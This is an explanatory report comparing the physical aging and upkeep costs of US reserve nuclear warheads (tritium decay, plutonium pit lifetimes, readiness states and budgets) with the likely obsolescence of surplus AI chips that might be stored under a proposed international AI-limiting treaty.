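# Aging of reserve nuclear warheads and obsolescence of stored AI chips

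## What are the two hedges, and what is the claim about them?

A hedge stockpile is a store of weapons or equipment that a state keeps out of use as insurance. The best-known example is the reserve of nuclear warheads that the United States has held since the early 1990s. The military could load these warheads onto missiles and aircraft if a deployed type turned out to be faulty or if relations with a rival broke down. Their parts decay, so the government has to keep spending money to keep them usable.

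A second reserve of this kind is so far only an idea. Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the specialised chips that AI systems need. States that signed one would probably own more chips than they could lawfully use, and some might prefer to store the extra ones under inspection, in case the agreement collapsed, instead of destroying them. AI chips have a reputation for going out of date quickly. This suggests an argument for destroying the extra chips now, since a state gives up very little if they will be worth very little in a few years anyway.

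### The warhead reserve

*Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, uses "hedge" for the practice of maintaining warheads to counter unforeseen events. It lists the catastrophic failure of a whole class of missile or warhead, an unexpected change in world politics, and advances in an adversary's weapons or defenses. Any of these could leave the military needing more working warheads than it has deployed.

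A state can prepare for that by keeping a production line running and building replacements as needed, or by storing finished warheads. The United States relied on production until 1991 and has relied on stored warheads since. Anna Péczeli describes the history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Hedging and Strategic Stability*. During the Cold War, both superpowers deployed most of their warheads and kept only small reserves, because their factories could replace the entire stockpile within a few years. The United States then closed several of its production plants and stopped test explosions. Its warheads were aging, and it could no longer count on making new ones if a type failed. In 1994, the Clinton administration made the idea of a hedge force official policy.

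Péczeli adds that the military and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that builds and maintains the warheads, have always wanted the hedge for different reasons. The military sees it as extra weapons in case the world becomes more dangerous, while the NNSA sees it as a supply of spares for an aging arsenal.

The most widely used public figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that publishes yearly estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The latest, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), gives the following approximate numbers for February 2026.

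| Category | US warheads |
|---|---|
| Deployed (on missiles, at bomber bases and in Europe) | 1,770 |
| In reserve, as a hedge | 1,930 |
| **Military stockpile** (deployed plus reserve) | **3,700** |
| Retired, intact, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 |
| **Total inventory** | **5,042** |

So slightly more than half of the usable American stockpile is in storage. Some of the stored warheads have all their parts installed, and others lack the short-lived ones. Retired weapons still exist but aren't part of the hedge, because the military has given them up. The hedge should shrink a little, since the government plans to retire several hundred of the 1,930 stored warheads before 2030.

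The estimated total is probably close. The last official count the US government released was 3,748 warheads for September 2023, and Kristensen and colleagues had estimated 3,708. The split between deployed and stored weapons is harder to check. The US government has published no data on its deployed strategic forces since May 2023, and New START, the US–Russian treaty that used to produce those data, expired in February 2026. The expiry also gives the hedge more practical importance, because each country could now move several hundred reserve warheads onto its launchers without breaking a treaty limit.

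Not every stored warhead is a hedge, though. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles worldwide, of which about 4,012 are deployed and the rest are in central storage. Much of that storage is how some countries normally run their forces. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated to 2026), a country table, lists 586 of China's 620 warheads as undeployed. Because these are most of China's arsenal, it would be odd to call them spares. The American reserve is the clearest case of a state deliberately keeping more warheads than it deploys, and most of the evidence about how a hedge ages and what it costs concerns that reserve.

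### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training and running AI models. Training is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and training a single model can take thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can usually do both.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, but hardware built for other purposes may also count if it can be repurposed. Because the draft acknowledges no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, it regulates computing capacity, however a chip is labeled.

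A FLOP (floating-point operation), the basic unit for measuring computing capacity, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it requires, and dividing that total by the chip's speed, in FLOP *per second*, gives the time the run takes.

The H100 is a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia, and it has become the usual yardstick for speed. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP per second on sixteen-bit numbers. (An earlier web version of the treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, rounds this to 990.) Other chips may work with longer or shorter numbers, so the definition also comes with a conversion formula:

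TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

TPP stands for Total Processing Performance. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip performs each second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations. An H100's TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. A chip with twice that score counts as two H100-equivalents.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, lists a mid-2025 price of around $500,000 for sixteen H100s, or roughly $31,000 each.

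The unit doesn't account for memory, which Scher and colleagues consider important but less so than speed. It also doesn't account for the chip's electricity use or price. An H100 that still works after ten years in a crate counts as one H100-equivalent, but most of the argument about stored chips depends on whether anybody would want it by then.

### Where surplus chips would come from

No agreement to limit AI in this way is in force, so the example here is the MIRI draft. It would ban training any new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The cap is low by current standards. According to MIRI, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the cap, by 2025.

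If Anyone Builds It calculates that sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. This assumes that they use eight-bit numbers (which doubles their speed) and run at 50 percent of their theoretical maximum (which halves it). On the same assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100s, which the same source treats as the top end of existing data centers, would complete the largest training run allowed under the cap in less than three hours.

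For the rest of the year, the owner could still lawfully use the chips to run existing models and, subject to approval, to do smaller training runs. The number of surplus chips would therefore depend on demand for that work, which could be considerable. A looser agreement with a higher cap would leave fewer chips unused.

Chips can be surplus either because there is no lawful work for them or because their owners cannot prove that their work is lawful. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, a facility has to shut down if inspectors cannot confirm that its chips are doing nothing prohibited. A chip with a legal use could therefore have to sit idle because its owner cannot convince a suspicious foreign government that the use is legal.

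### Three things to do with them

One option is **permitted use under monitoring**. The chips stay on, and their owners use them for work the agreement allows, such as running old models or non-AI computing. Somebody has to check that the owners keep to this work. *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists possible methods: on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning a declared job elsewhere to check the declaration.

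Another is **monitored storage**. The chips stay powered off in declared places, and inspectors confirm that they are unused. This should be simpler than monitoring a working data center, since inspectors only need to check that the chips are present and off. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions verified power-off as the fallback for chips that are not safe to use.

The last is **destruction**, with other parties watching to confirm that the chips are gone and not just moved to another building. In the MIRI proposals this is mostly a last resort. According to the commentary on If Anyone Builds It, destruction might become necessary if a state kept violating the treaty.

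A state can turn a stored chip back on, but it can replace a destroyed one only by making or buying another. Being able to restart stored chips would make them useful as a hedge, and it might also lead other states to object to the storage. Scher and colleagues discuss the worry that a country with chips at hand could abandon the agreement and build dangerous AI before anyone could intervene. The nuclear hedge has the same problem. Péczeli warned that the large American reserve, though in storage, might feed Russian suspicions and hinder further arms reductions.

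MIRI does not propose a chip hedge. Under its scheme, chips are turned off because they are unsafe to leave on, and MIRI would not want a state to keep them in reserve. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, and MIRI explains that the other members could use that time to ensure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The idea of storing chips as insurance is an extrapolation from what states do with warheads. It is a fairly natural one, since a government that doubts whether a treaty will last has an obvious motive to keep something in reserve.

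### Aging and obsolescence

Things in storage can lose their worth in two quite different ways.

*Physical aging* is loss of function caused by decaying materials or failing parts. For example, a car left in a garage for long enough will not start because its battery has gone flat.

*Obsolescence* is when an object loses value because something better exists, even though it works as well as it ever did. A DVD player kept in its box for fifteen years may play discs perfectly, but few people would pay much for it now that they can stream films.

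Aging and obsolescence can each affect both warheads and chips. NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* describes warhead components degrading over time, "as with any complex mechanical system", and separately gives component obsolescence as one reason for altering a weapon. Some chips will eventually break too. Aging is usually seen as the main problem for warheads and obsolescence as the main problem for chips. This is a claim about relative importance, so it needs evidence about both processes in warheads and in chips.

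Physical aging and obsolescence call for different remedies. An owner can often deal with physical aging by replacing the part that has failed, but maintenance does nothing for a chip whose only fault is that a rival owns a faster one. Obsolescence, unlike physical aging, happens only because other people build something better. An agreement that limited AI might also limit the making of better chips, and the speed at which stored chips became obsolete would then depend partly on the agreement.

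### The claim

The steps below reconstruct the argument for destroying surplus chips so that each one can be tested separately.

1. Stored chips lose most of their worth within a few years.
2. A reserve that will soon be worthless is a poor reason to refuse destruction.
3. So destruction should be easier to accept for chips than for warheads.

"Worth" in Premise 1 could mean a chip's market price or what a government could do with the chip on the day the agreement collapsed. These might fall at very different speeds. It is also unclear whether the chip would lose its worth at the same rate if nobody were allowed to make newer ones.

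Premise 2 seems plausible, but it is a claim about how governments behave, so it should be checked against whether they have given up reserve weapons because the weapons were wearing out. A sceptic could also object that a hedge that lasts three years is still worth having if the danger might arrive in the second year. How much a state would lose by giving up the hedge depends on how quickly it could get replacements.

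Line 3, the conclusion, does not quite follow from the other two lines, because it compares chips with warheads and neither premise mentions warheads. The argument must also assume that reserve warheads keep their worth for much longer than chips, at a cost that governments are willing to pay. It must assume, too, that the expected life of a reserve is a large part of what makes a state unwilling to destroy it. If states keep their reserves mainly because their rivals do, destruction would be no easier to agree on, however quickly chips went out of date.

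## What decays in a stored warhead, and how fast?

American warheads need tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half about every twelve years, to work as designed. Most of the other parts last for decades, and the plutonium may last for a century or more. How long a reserve warhead lasts therefore depends a good deal on what its owner removes before storing it. This complicates the argument for destroying surplus chips, which depends on warheads lasting far longer in storage than chips do.

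### Tritium

A modern warhead explodes in two stages, called the primary and the secondary. Ordinary explosives in the primary crush a hollow plutonium shell (the pit) and start a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. The energy from the primary sets off the secondary, which usually supplies most of the yield.

Without boosting, the pit would blow apart before much of its plutonium had split. Boosting gets more energy from the same material, according to *Tritium Stewardship*, a page from the Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL) in South Carolina. A small reservoir in the warhead supplies a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The heat of the chain reaction makes them fuse, and the fusion releases fast neutrons that split more of the plutonium.

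A warhead short of tritium could lose much more than the boost, because a weak primary may fail to drive the secondary. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) states that the key requirement for a primary is to produce enough yield to do this. According to a web article by the Lyncean Group, the Department of Energy reported in 1999 that no weapon in the US arsenal could function as designed without tritium.

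The half-life of tritium is 12.32 years, according to the National Nuclear Data Center, which maintains reference data on atomic nuclei. If a reservoir starts with an amount N<sub>0</sub>, the amount left after t years is:

N(t) = N<sub>0</sub> × 0.5<sup>t/12.32</sup>

For one year the exponent is 1/12.32, or about 0.081, and 0.5 to that power is 0.945, so about 5.5 percent of the tritium decays in a year. Savannah River Site's *Nuclear Deterrence* gives the same rate.

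| Years since filling | Tritium left | Tritium lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 57% | 43% |
| 20 | 32% | 68% |

Keeping a warhead cool and dry may slow corrosion, but tritium decays at the same rate in a bunker as on a missile.

The table does not show when a given warhead would stop working as designed, because governments do not publish how much tritium each type needs. Designers can add more than the minimum, but this gets expensive quickly. Suppose a warhead needs at least 57 percent of its first filling and can therefore go ten years without a refill. Doubling the filling would add 12.32 years, and adding another 12.32 years would take four times the original amount.

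Each tritium atom that decays becomes an atom of helium-3, a light form of helium that cannot replace the lost tritium. A reservoir that began with 100 tritium atoms will hold 57 of them after ten years, along with 43 atoms of helium-3. According to SRNL, both tritium and helium-3 can crack the reservoir's metal over a long period. SRNL researchers test for this by exposing pre-cracked samples to tritium gas and slowly pulling them apart. Because of this cracking, adding extra tritium at the start would not make a reservoir last forever.

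For these reasons the military exchanges reservoirs on a schedule and returns the old ones to the Savannah River Site for recycling. According to a fact sheet from the site, workers pump the old gas through a bed of material that separates the helium-3 from the hydrogen, and then separate the tritium from the deuterium. They remix the two in an exact ratio, load a reservoir to the correct pressure, pinch its stem shut and weld it. Recycling recovers only the tritium that has not decayed, so the site also extracts new tritium, at considerable expense, from rods irradiated in civilian power reactors.

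### The other parts

The Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) defines a limited-life component as one that degrades with age and needs periodic replacement. The category includes tritium reservoirs, batteries, and neutron generators, which supply the neutrons that start the chain reaction. NNSA sets an exchange schedule for each type of warhead and tracks the weapons by serial number. According to the Department of Defense, Navy and Air Force technicians do most of the exchanges at military facilities. The Pantex Plant in Texas handles jobs that require more disassembly than those technicians are authorized to do.

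Other parts have no such routine schedule, but they change too. In a November 2006 press release on plutonium, NNSA also listed the aging of high explosives and other organic components (which would include plastics and adhesives) and the corrosion of uranium and plutonium parts. According to the Department of Defense, component age and corrosion cause most of the problems that now lead to warhead alterations and modifications.

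Electronics can wear out, and they can also become impossible to replace with identical parts. Refurbishment teams try to copy the original non-nuclear parts as closely as they can, but often have to change the design because nobody makes the old technology any more. This is a fairly mild form of obsolescence, since newer technology doesn't make the old part work any worse and the problem arises only when someone needs a spare.

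The current US warhead types date from the 1970s and 1980s, and all have outlived their original design life of 20 years. The W76, a submarine warhead, entered the stockpile in 1978, and the first refurbished one returned in 2008. The W78, which sits on land-based missiles, entered in 1979 and has had no life-extension program. The Department of Defense planned to start replacing it in about 2030, when its nuclear parts would be around 50 years old. According to NNSA, warheads in the stockpile were built or last refurbished an average of about 28 years ago.

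Warheads can last longer than 20 years because engineers can inspect the parts and keep those that are still good. In 2009, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the life-extension programs. *JASON LEP Study* (Lewis, 2009) quotes its finding that the changes from aging and refurbishment had not increased the risk to the certification of deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists highlighted JASON's conclusion that the same methods could extend warhead lifetimes "for decades". JASON was more worried about the workforce. It warned that unstable programs, a perceived loss of importance and a worsening work environment threatened the expertise that every way of extending warhead life depends on.

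To find parts that have gone bad, NNSA draws warheads at random, usually eleven from each family of related types, and dismantles and tests them. The Department of Defense expects this to reveal, with 90 percent assurance and within two years, any fault present in at least a tenth of the warheads of a type. Drawing eleven warheads a year would meet that expectation, because when one warhead in ten has a fault, the chance that all 22 drawn over two years are sound is 0.9<sup>22</sup>, or about 10 percent.

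Rarer faults are much harder to catch. If one warhead in fifty had the fault, the same 22 samples would include a faulty one only about 36 percent of the time. Surveillance also uses up warheads, because roughly one sample per family each year undergoes destructive tests on its nuclear parts and cannot be reassembled.

### How long do plutonium pits last?

Pits matter most for the long-term life of the reserve, because the United States lost the ability to make them in large numbers when its Rocky Flats plant stopped production in 1989. Life-extension programs reuse the old pits. If pits failed after fifty years, replacing the electronics and tritium would not keep the warheads working.

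Plutonium damages itself as it decays. When an atom of plutonium-239 decays, it emits a helium nucleus and becomes uranium-235, and the recoiling uranium atom knocks thousands of its neighbours out of position. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012), each plutonium atom is knocked out of position about once every ten years on average. About 90 percent of the displaced atoms return to a normal position within a fraction of a second. The rest leave defects in the metal, and the helium gathers in tiny bubbles. In some other irradiated metals, such damage builds up to a threshold, after which the metal suddenly swells. The concern is that a pit could swell in the same way, which would make it lose its exact shape and perform much worse.

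The change in the pit's chemical make-up matters less. About half a percent of the alloy is plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of 14.4 years, and the rest changes far more slowly. Hemley and colleagues calculated that if this were the only aging process, pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years.

Before 2006, the government assumed it could not rely on plutonium beyond 45 to 60 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plutonium in nukes found to last longer*. The Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories were studying how long plutonium lasts, and NNSA asked JASON to check their work. NNSA announced the result in November 2006, and the public version of JASON's report, by Hemley and colleagues, is dated January 2007.

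The laboratories looked for effects of age in the records of past underground nuclear tests, which had used pits of different ages. They also measured the properties of old plutonium and of plutonium that they had aged artificially. Then they ran computer simulations of a primary exploding, changing the properties of the metal with its age.

To turn this into a lifetime, they compared a margin, M, with an uncertainty, U. The margin is how far the expected performance of the primary exceeds what the weapon needs, and the uncertainty is how wrong that estimate might be. A pit reaches the end of its credible life when the two are equal. If aging takes an amount S off the margin each year and the uncertainty hardly changes, the lifetime T is:

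T = (M<sub>0</sub> − U<sub>0</sub>) / S

Here M<sub>0</sub> and U<sub>0</sub> are the margin and uncertainty for a new pit. The real numbers are secret, so this example uses invented ones. With a margin of 10, an uncertainty of 4 and a loss of 0.05 a year, the pit lasts 120 years. If the uncertainty is 7, it lasts only 60. Scientists can therefore lengthen or shorten a pit's credible lifetime by learning more about it, even though the metal has not changed. If a design's margin was small from the start, a slight change in the estimates makes a large difference to that lifetime.

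Hemley and colleagues concluded that most types of primary have "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" as far as plutonium is concerned. For types with a minimum of 100 years or less, the laboratories had already proposed or begun remedies. The nuclear-test records contained no evidence that aging would cause harm within a century. Aged plutonium gets stronger in slow laboratory tests, but it was unclear how this related to the metal's strength under the violent conditions of an implosion.

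The laboratories' minimum of 85 years does not necessarily conflict with JASON's figure of 100, though news reports often suggest it does. Eighty-five years could be the minimum for the weakest case, while JASON's figure applies to most types, with the remedies addressing the rest.

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then mixed ordinary plutonium with 7.5 percent plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 87 years, so that damage built up 16 times as fast. By 2012, the oldest of these samples had an equivalent age of 150 years, and the naturally aged ones had reached 50. The laboratory found no sudden swelling in either group, and its measurements suggested that the metal's volume would grow by only about 0.25 percent over a century. Helium bubbles stopped growing when they were one or two nanometers across. The metal did become more brittle, but the laboratory did not consider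 its age-related changes a concern.

Los Alamos objected when an activist group used this work to argue against building a pit factory. The laboratory's *Los Alamos Talking points* called the lifetime of plutonium and the lifetime of a pit "two different things entirely". Livermore had tested small samples under ordinary conditions, which could not establish how a whole pit would behave in a weapon. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads "150 years" as the life of a warhead. Still, Los Alamos agreed that plutonium aging did not require the government to replace the pits in deployed weapons.

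JASON returned to the subject in November 2019 with a short letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress. By then, experiments had found some changes with age in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. JASON saw no impending problem, but it warned that the computer codes might not be valid for old pits. It also complained that research on aging had received too little priority since 2006, and urged the government to restore pit manufacturing as quickly as possible. It estimated that, even under the best conditions, some pits in the stockpile would be about 80 years old by the time new ones could replace them.

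According to the letter, changing the composition and concentration of the boost gas can also increase a primary's margin, and the laboratories had done this, or were doing it, for the primaries in the stockpile. Adjusting the gas, whose tritium decays faster than anything else in the warhead, can therefore help make up for slow changes in the part that is hardest to replace.

The newest assessment is JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), finished in March. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA released the unclassified summary in August but withheld the full report. JASON confirmed that researchers began to see some aging effects after 2010, but described the changes as gradual and too small to cast doubt on current weapons performance. It did not give a new estimate of pit lifetime in years. Updated assessments for each weapon system are due by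 fiscal year 2030. A planned facility for testing plutonium without a nuclear explosion is behind schedule.

NNSA and its critics draw different lessons from this. NNSA describes replacing old pits as a proactive measure to keep the arsenal reliable. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) accuses the agency of hurrying to fix a problem "that elite scientists say doesn't exist". This goes further than JASON did, since JASON reports aging effects and recommends having some capability to make pits in case those effects get worse. But JASON's summary gives little reason to think that most existing pits are about to fail.

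The average pit is about 43 years old, according to *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Under the lifetimes planners assumed before 2006, many pits would now be near or past the end of their lives. Under the 2007 findings, a typical pit has more than 50 years left. The Department of Defense set notional replacement dates at which the nuclear parts would be about 45 to 75 years old, within the 100-year minimum lifetime for most types. The main doubt is whether old plutonium behaves in an implosion as the simulations predict. A nuclear explosive test could settle this, but the United States has not carried one out since 1992.

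### Six states of readiness

Because a warhead's parts age at different speeds, a country can save a lot of work by storing warheads without their short-lived parts. The Department of Defense sorts the US stockpile into six readiness states. The first three make up the active stockpile, and the other three the inactive stockpile.

| Readiness state | Purpose | What it does without |
|---|---|---|
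| 1. Active ready | Wartime use | Nothing |
| 2. Active hedge | Replacing faulty weapons or adding to the deployed force | A place on a missile or aircraft |
| 3. Active logistics | Keeping maintenance and exchanges moving | Sometimes full assembly; the tritium system may be stored nearby |
| 4. Inactive hedge | The same purposes as the active hedge | Tritium, and sometimes fresh neutron generators and batteries |
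| 5. Inactive logistics | Supplying surveillance samples and other logistical needs | Tritium, and sometimes full assembly |
| 6. Inactive reserve | Long-term insurance against failures in refurbished weapons | Tritium, other fresh short-lived parts and all future refurbishments |

All of these warheads get safety checks, but only some of the inactive ones get reliability estimates. Leaving the inactive reserve out of refurbishment makes sense because, if the program introduced a fault into every warhead it worked on, the reserve warheads would still be free of it.

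A stored warhead needs new tritium reservoirs only while it is active. An inactive warhead has had its tritium removed, so the yearly loss of 5.5 percent no longer limits how long it can sit in storage. Its batteries and neutron generators may continue to age, but this matters little if technicians are going to replace them before the warhead returns to service. The other parts that age are mainly the explosives, plastics, electronics and pit, which change over decades. The warhead still needs safety checks and occasional refurbishment.

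Tritium keeps decaying after it is removed from a warhead. The Department of Defense returns it to a national repository, where it can supply other warheads. If a government instead set aside the tritium from 100 identical warheads to refill them later, it would have enough for 57 after ten years and only 32 after twenty, and would need another source for the rest. An inactive reserve can last for decades, but only if its owner maintains a supply of tritium.

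### Bringing a warhead back into service

The Department of Defense describes the work of reactivation in several places. Put together, the steps look like this:

1. NNSA prepares a filled tritium reservoir and any other short-lived parts, and sends them to the depot where the warhead is stored.
2. If the warhead has missed a refurbishment that it needs, specialists carry it out. Work that goes beyond what military technicians may do takes place at Pantex.
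3. Technicians install the short-lived parts, and the warhead moves from the inactive to the active stockpile.
4. NNSA validates its safety and evaluates its reliability, as it does for other active warheads.
5. A secure NNSA vehicle takes it from the depot to an operational base.
6. Military crews load it onto a missile or make it available for an aircraft.

The United States routinely reactivates stored warheads on a small scale. When NNSA picks a deployed warhead for surveillance, a logistics warhead takes its place on the missile. NNSA then sends short-lived parts to a depot, where technicians reactivate another warhead to replace the logistics warhead. There is therefore little doubt that reactivation works for single weapons. Reactivating hundreds at once would be harder, since they would all need tritium, technicians and transport at the same time.

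US Strategic Command sets what the Department of Defense calls "prescribed activation timelines", but no official figures are public. Activation probably takes much less time for a warhead that lacks only its short-lived parts than for one that also needs refurbishment. NNSA delivered just over 200 modernized weapons in 2023, the most in any year since the Cold War. At that pace, refurbishing 1,000 neglected warheads would take about five years, even if the plants dropped all their other warhead work.

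## What does it cost to keep reserve warheads usable?

Keeping one more warhead in the American reserve probably costs between $30,000 and $450,000 a year, depending mainly on whether the government refurbishes it. Both figures are rough estimates. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which contains NNSA's budget request, has a line for each type of warhead and each kind of work but no separate line for the hedge.

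The full request is much larger, at $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Most of this would go to laboratories, factories and guards that the deployed warheads need whether or not the country keeps a reserve. Congress can still change the amounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, the House Armed Services Committee's bill would authorize $32.8 billion, the full amount NNSA requested for weapons and its other work.

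### Checking for faults

NNSA has to check that the warheads still work, so each year it samples about eleven from each family and sends them to the Pantex Plant, where technicians take them apart. Some parts undergo laboratory tests on site, including spinning in a centrifuge that imitates the forces of flight. Engineers also examine materials for signs of aging and inspect, without cutting them open, some of the sealed units that hold a warhead's second stage. After the tests, technicians can reassemble a warhead and send it back to a depot, where it joins the inactive stockpile.

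For other tests, engineers build a joint test assembly, a copy of the weapon with no nuclear material inside, which the military flies on the real missile or drops as a bomb. NNSA considers these flight tests among its most important sources of data.

When a test gives an unexpected result, engineers investigate what caused it, how many other warheads have the same fault, and whether it affects safety or performance. Their findings go into an annual assessment report for each type of warhead, and then into a report on the whole stockpile for the President. The law requires these assessments, which determine whether each type can remain certified without a nuclear test explosion.

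Details of defects are mostly secret, but the Department of Energy mentions some repairs. In 2027, it plans to repair W78s, and to repair and rebuild W87-0s, for which it is making new firing sets (the electronics that set off the detonators). This work could be meant to fix faults or to replace old parts as planned.

Adding warheads to an existing type hardly increases the cost of this testing. Eleven random samples are about as likely to reveal a fault that affects a tenth of the warheads whether there are 300 of them or 1,000. Keeping an extra *type* in reserve adds more to the cost because it needs its own assessments and test flights, and usually its own samples. The B83 bomb, which the military intends to retire, still accounts for $20.7 million of the 2027 request.

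### What refurbishment replaces

Until 1989, the United States usually replaced its warheads with newer designs before the old ones wore out. According to *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure* (Scheber, 2025), this ended when the plutonium pit factory closed abruptly while making parts for the W88, a submarine warhead. The government canceled the rest of the order with only about a third of the planned W88s complete, then asked the weapons laboratories to extend the lives of the warheads it already had.

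In a life-extension program, engineers decide whether to reuse, refurbish or replace each component. They keep the old pit but may replace almost everything else. The Department of Defense's list of replaceable parts includes explosives, detonators, fuzes, casings, power sources, neutron generators, safety and security devices, and electronics. The programs often add improvements too. The refurbished W80-4, for example, will have a less sensitive explosive in its first stage, which makes an accidental detonation less likely. It also has to fit a new cruise missile.

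The table covers three life extensions and one new warhead, the W87-1, which is based on an older design and will replace the W78 on land-based missiles. The last column gives the number of years from the first refurbished warhead to the notional date when the Department of Defense, in its 2020 plans, expected to start replacing that type.

| Program | Published cost | First warhead | Years gained |
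|---|---|---|---|
| W76-1 | $1.07 billion planned for 2005–2009 | 2008 | 37–39 |
| B61-12 | $43.5 million for winding down in 2025–2026 | Planned for 2020 | 20–30 |
| W80-4 | $7.2 billion for 2025–2031 | Planned for 2025, now 2027 | 15–30 |
| W87-1 | $15.9 billion in total | Planned for about 2030, now 2033 | Not applicable |

Only the W87-1 figure covers a whole program. The W76-1 figure comes from the *FY 2005 Congressional Budget* and leaves out everything after 2009. The W80-4 figure adds up two years of approved funding, the 2027 request and four years of projections. The government also doesn't publish how many warheads of each type it refurbishes, so calculating a cost per warhead requires some guesswork.

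Even the W87-1 total, which comes from a 2023 cost report and includes expected inflation, may be out of date. The latest budget documents mention a new cost report, which suggests that NNSA has revised its estimate (Liang 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*).

Delays are common. The W80-4 is about two years behind the 2020 plan and the W87-1 about three. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) still listed the B61-12 as in production in October 2024, and the bomb moved to routine upkeep in fiscal 2026. However, Williams (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the W80-4's second stage had reached production 18 months ahead of its current schedule.

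Delaying a replacement warhead adds the cost of maintaining the old one in the meantime. The Department of Energy has requested $122.9 million to maintain the W78 in 2027, up 12 percent. It attributes the increase partly to studies of how the W78 is aging, which it needs because the warhead has to stay in service longer.

Scheber thinks another drawback of the life-extension approach is that it uses only some of the skills needed to design and build a warhead. He quotes a former laboratory director who called the programs completed so far "modest" in complexity and complained of their "very long timelines". Scheber proposes designing and building new warheads or prototypes. Someone who doubts that new warheads are a good idea can still accept his point about time. A government that finds a fault today cannot expect a refurbished warhead next year unless a production line for that type is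 already running.

### Tritium from a power station

Active warheads also need tritium, which decays by about 5.5 percent a year. The United States makes it at Watts Bar, a civilian nuclear power station in Tennessee that also generates electricity during production. The station's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), is a federal power company that has made tritium there for NNSA since 2004.

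To make tritium, operators load stainless steel rods containing a lithium compound and zirconium into the reactor alongside the fuel. Neutrons from the fuel split lithium atoms into tritium and helium, and the zirconium helps hold the tritium inside the rod. After a cycle of about 18 months, the operators remove the rods, and NNSA ships them to the Savannah River Site. Workers there extract the tritium and add it to the gas recycled from old reservoirs and dismantled weapons.

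The rods leak some of their tritium into the reactor's cooling water. In 1999, planners expected each rod to lose about one curie (a unit of radioactivity) a year, out of roughly 10,000 curies produced. Actual losses were higher, which limited how much tritium the plant could make. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NNSA had redesigned several components of the rods but had not solved the problem.

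Production has grown since then. For 2027, the Department of Energy plans to have 1,824 rods in one Watts Bar reactor and up to 1,920 in the other. If each rod produces about 10,000 curies of tritium, or just over a gram, two full reactors would produce about 3.9 kilograms per 18-month cycle, or 2.6 kilograms a year.

The budget line that pays for tritium received $520 million in 2026, and the department has requested $881 million for 2027. Tritium costs less than these totals because the line also pays for work on uranium enrichment, some of it for the Navy's reactors. The line doesn't cover a new tritium-handling building at Savannah River, which received a separate $437 million.

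Making tritium requires uranium fuel that is free of any promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. According to World Nuclear News' *Future US enrichment needs require clarification*, the uranium, technology and equipment must all come from the United States. The country could no longer produce such fuel after a plant in Kentucky closed in 2013. At the time, NNSA expected to run out of this fuel in 2027. It has since found ways to stretch the supply, and the Department of Energy now expects it to last until the early 2040s.

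GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) estimates that three long-term enrichment efforts to replace the lost plant will cost $140 billion through 2105, or about $1.8 billion a year on average. This covers naval fuel as well as tritium. Nearly all of it would still be necessary with a much smaller reserve, because submarines need fuel however many warheads are in storage, and deployed warheads need tritium too.

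### What the deployed force pays for already

The important distinction is between fixed costs, which stay the same if the reserve grows or shrinks a little, and marginal cost, the extra expense of keeping one more warhead. This is how the 2027 request divides up:

| Budget item | Request | Effect of one more reserve warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Modernizing factories and materials supply, including tritium | $8.8 billion | Very small, mainly more tritium |
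| Running, repairing and replacing facilities | $4.8 billion | Almost none |
| Research, computing and experiments | $4.6 billion | Almost none |
| Refurbishing and designing warheads | $3.2 billion | One more to build, if it gets refurbished |
| Guarding sites, transport, computer systems and pensions | $2.9 billion | Very small |
| Upkeep of particular warhead types | $1.1 billion | Some extra parts and maintenance |
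| Shared production work | $1.1 billion | Small |
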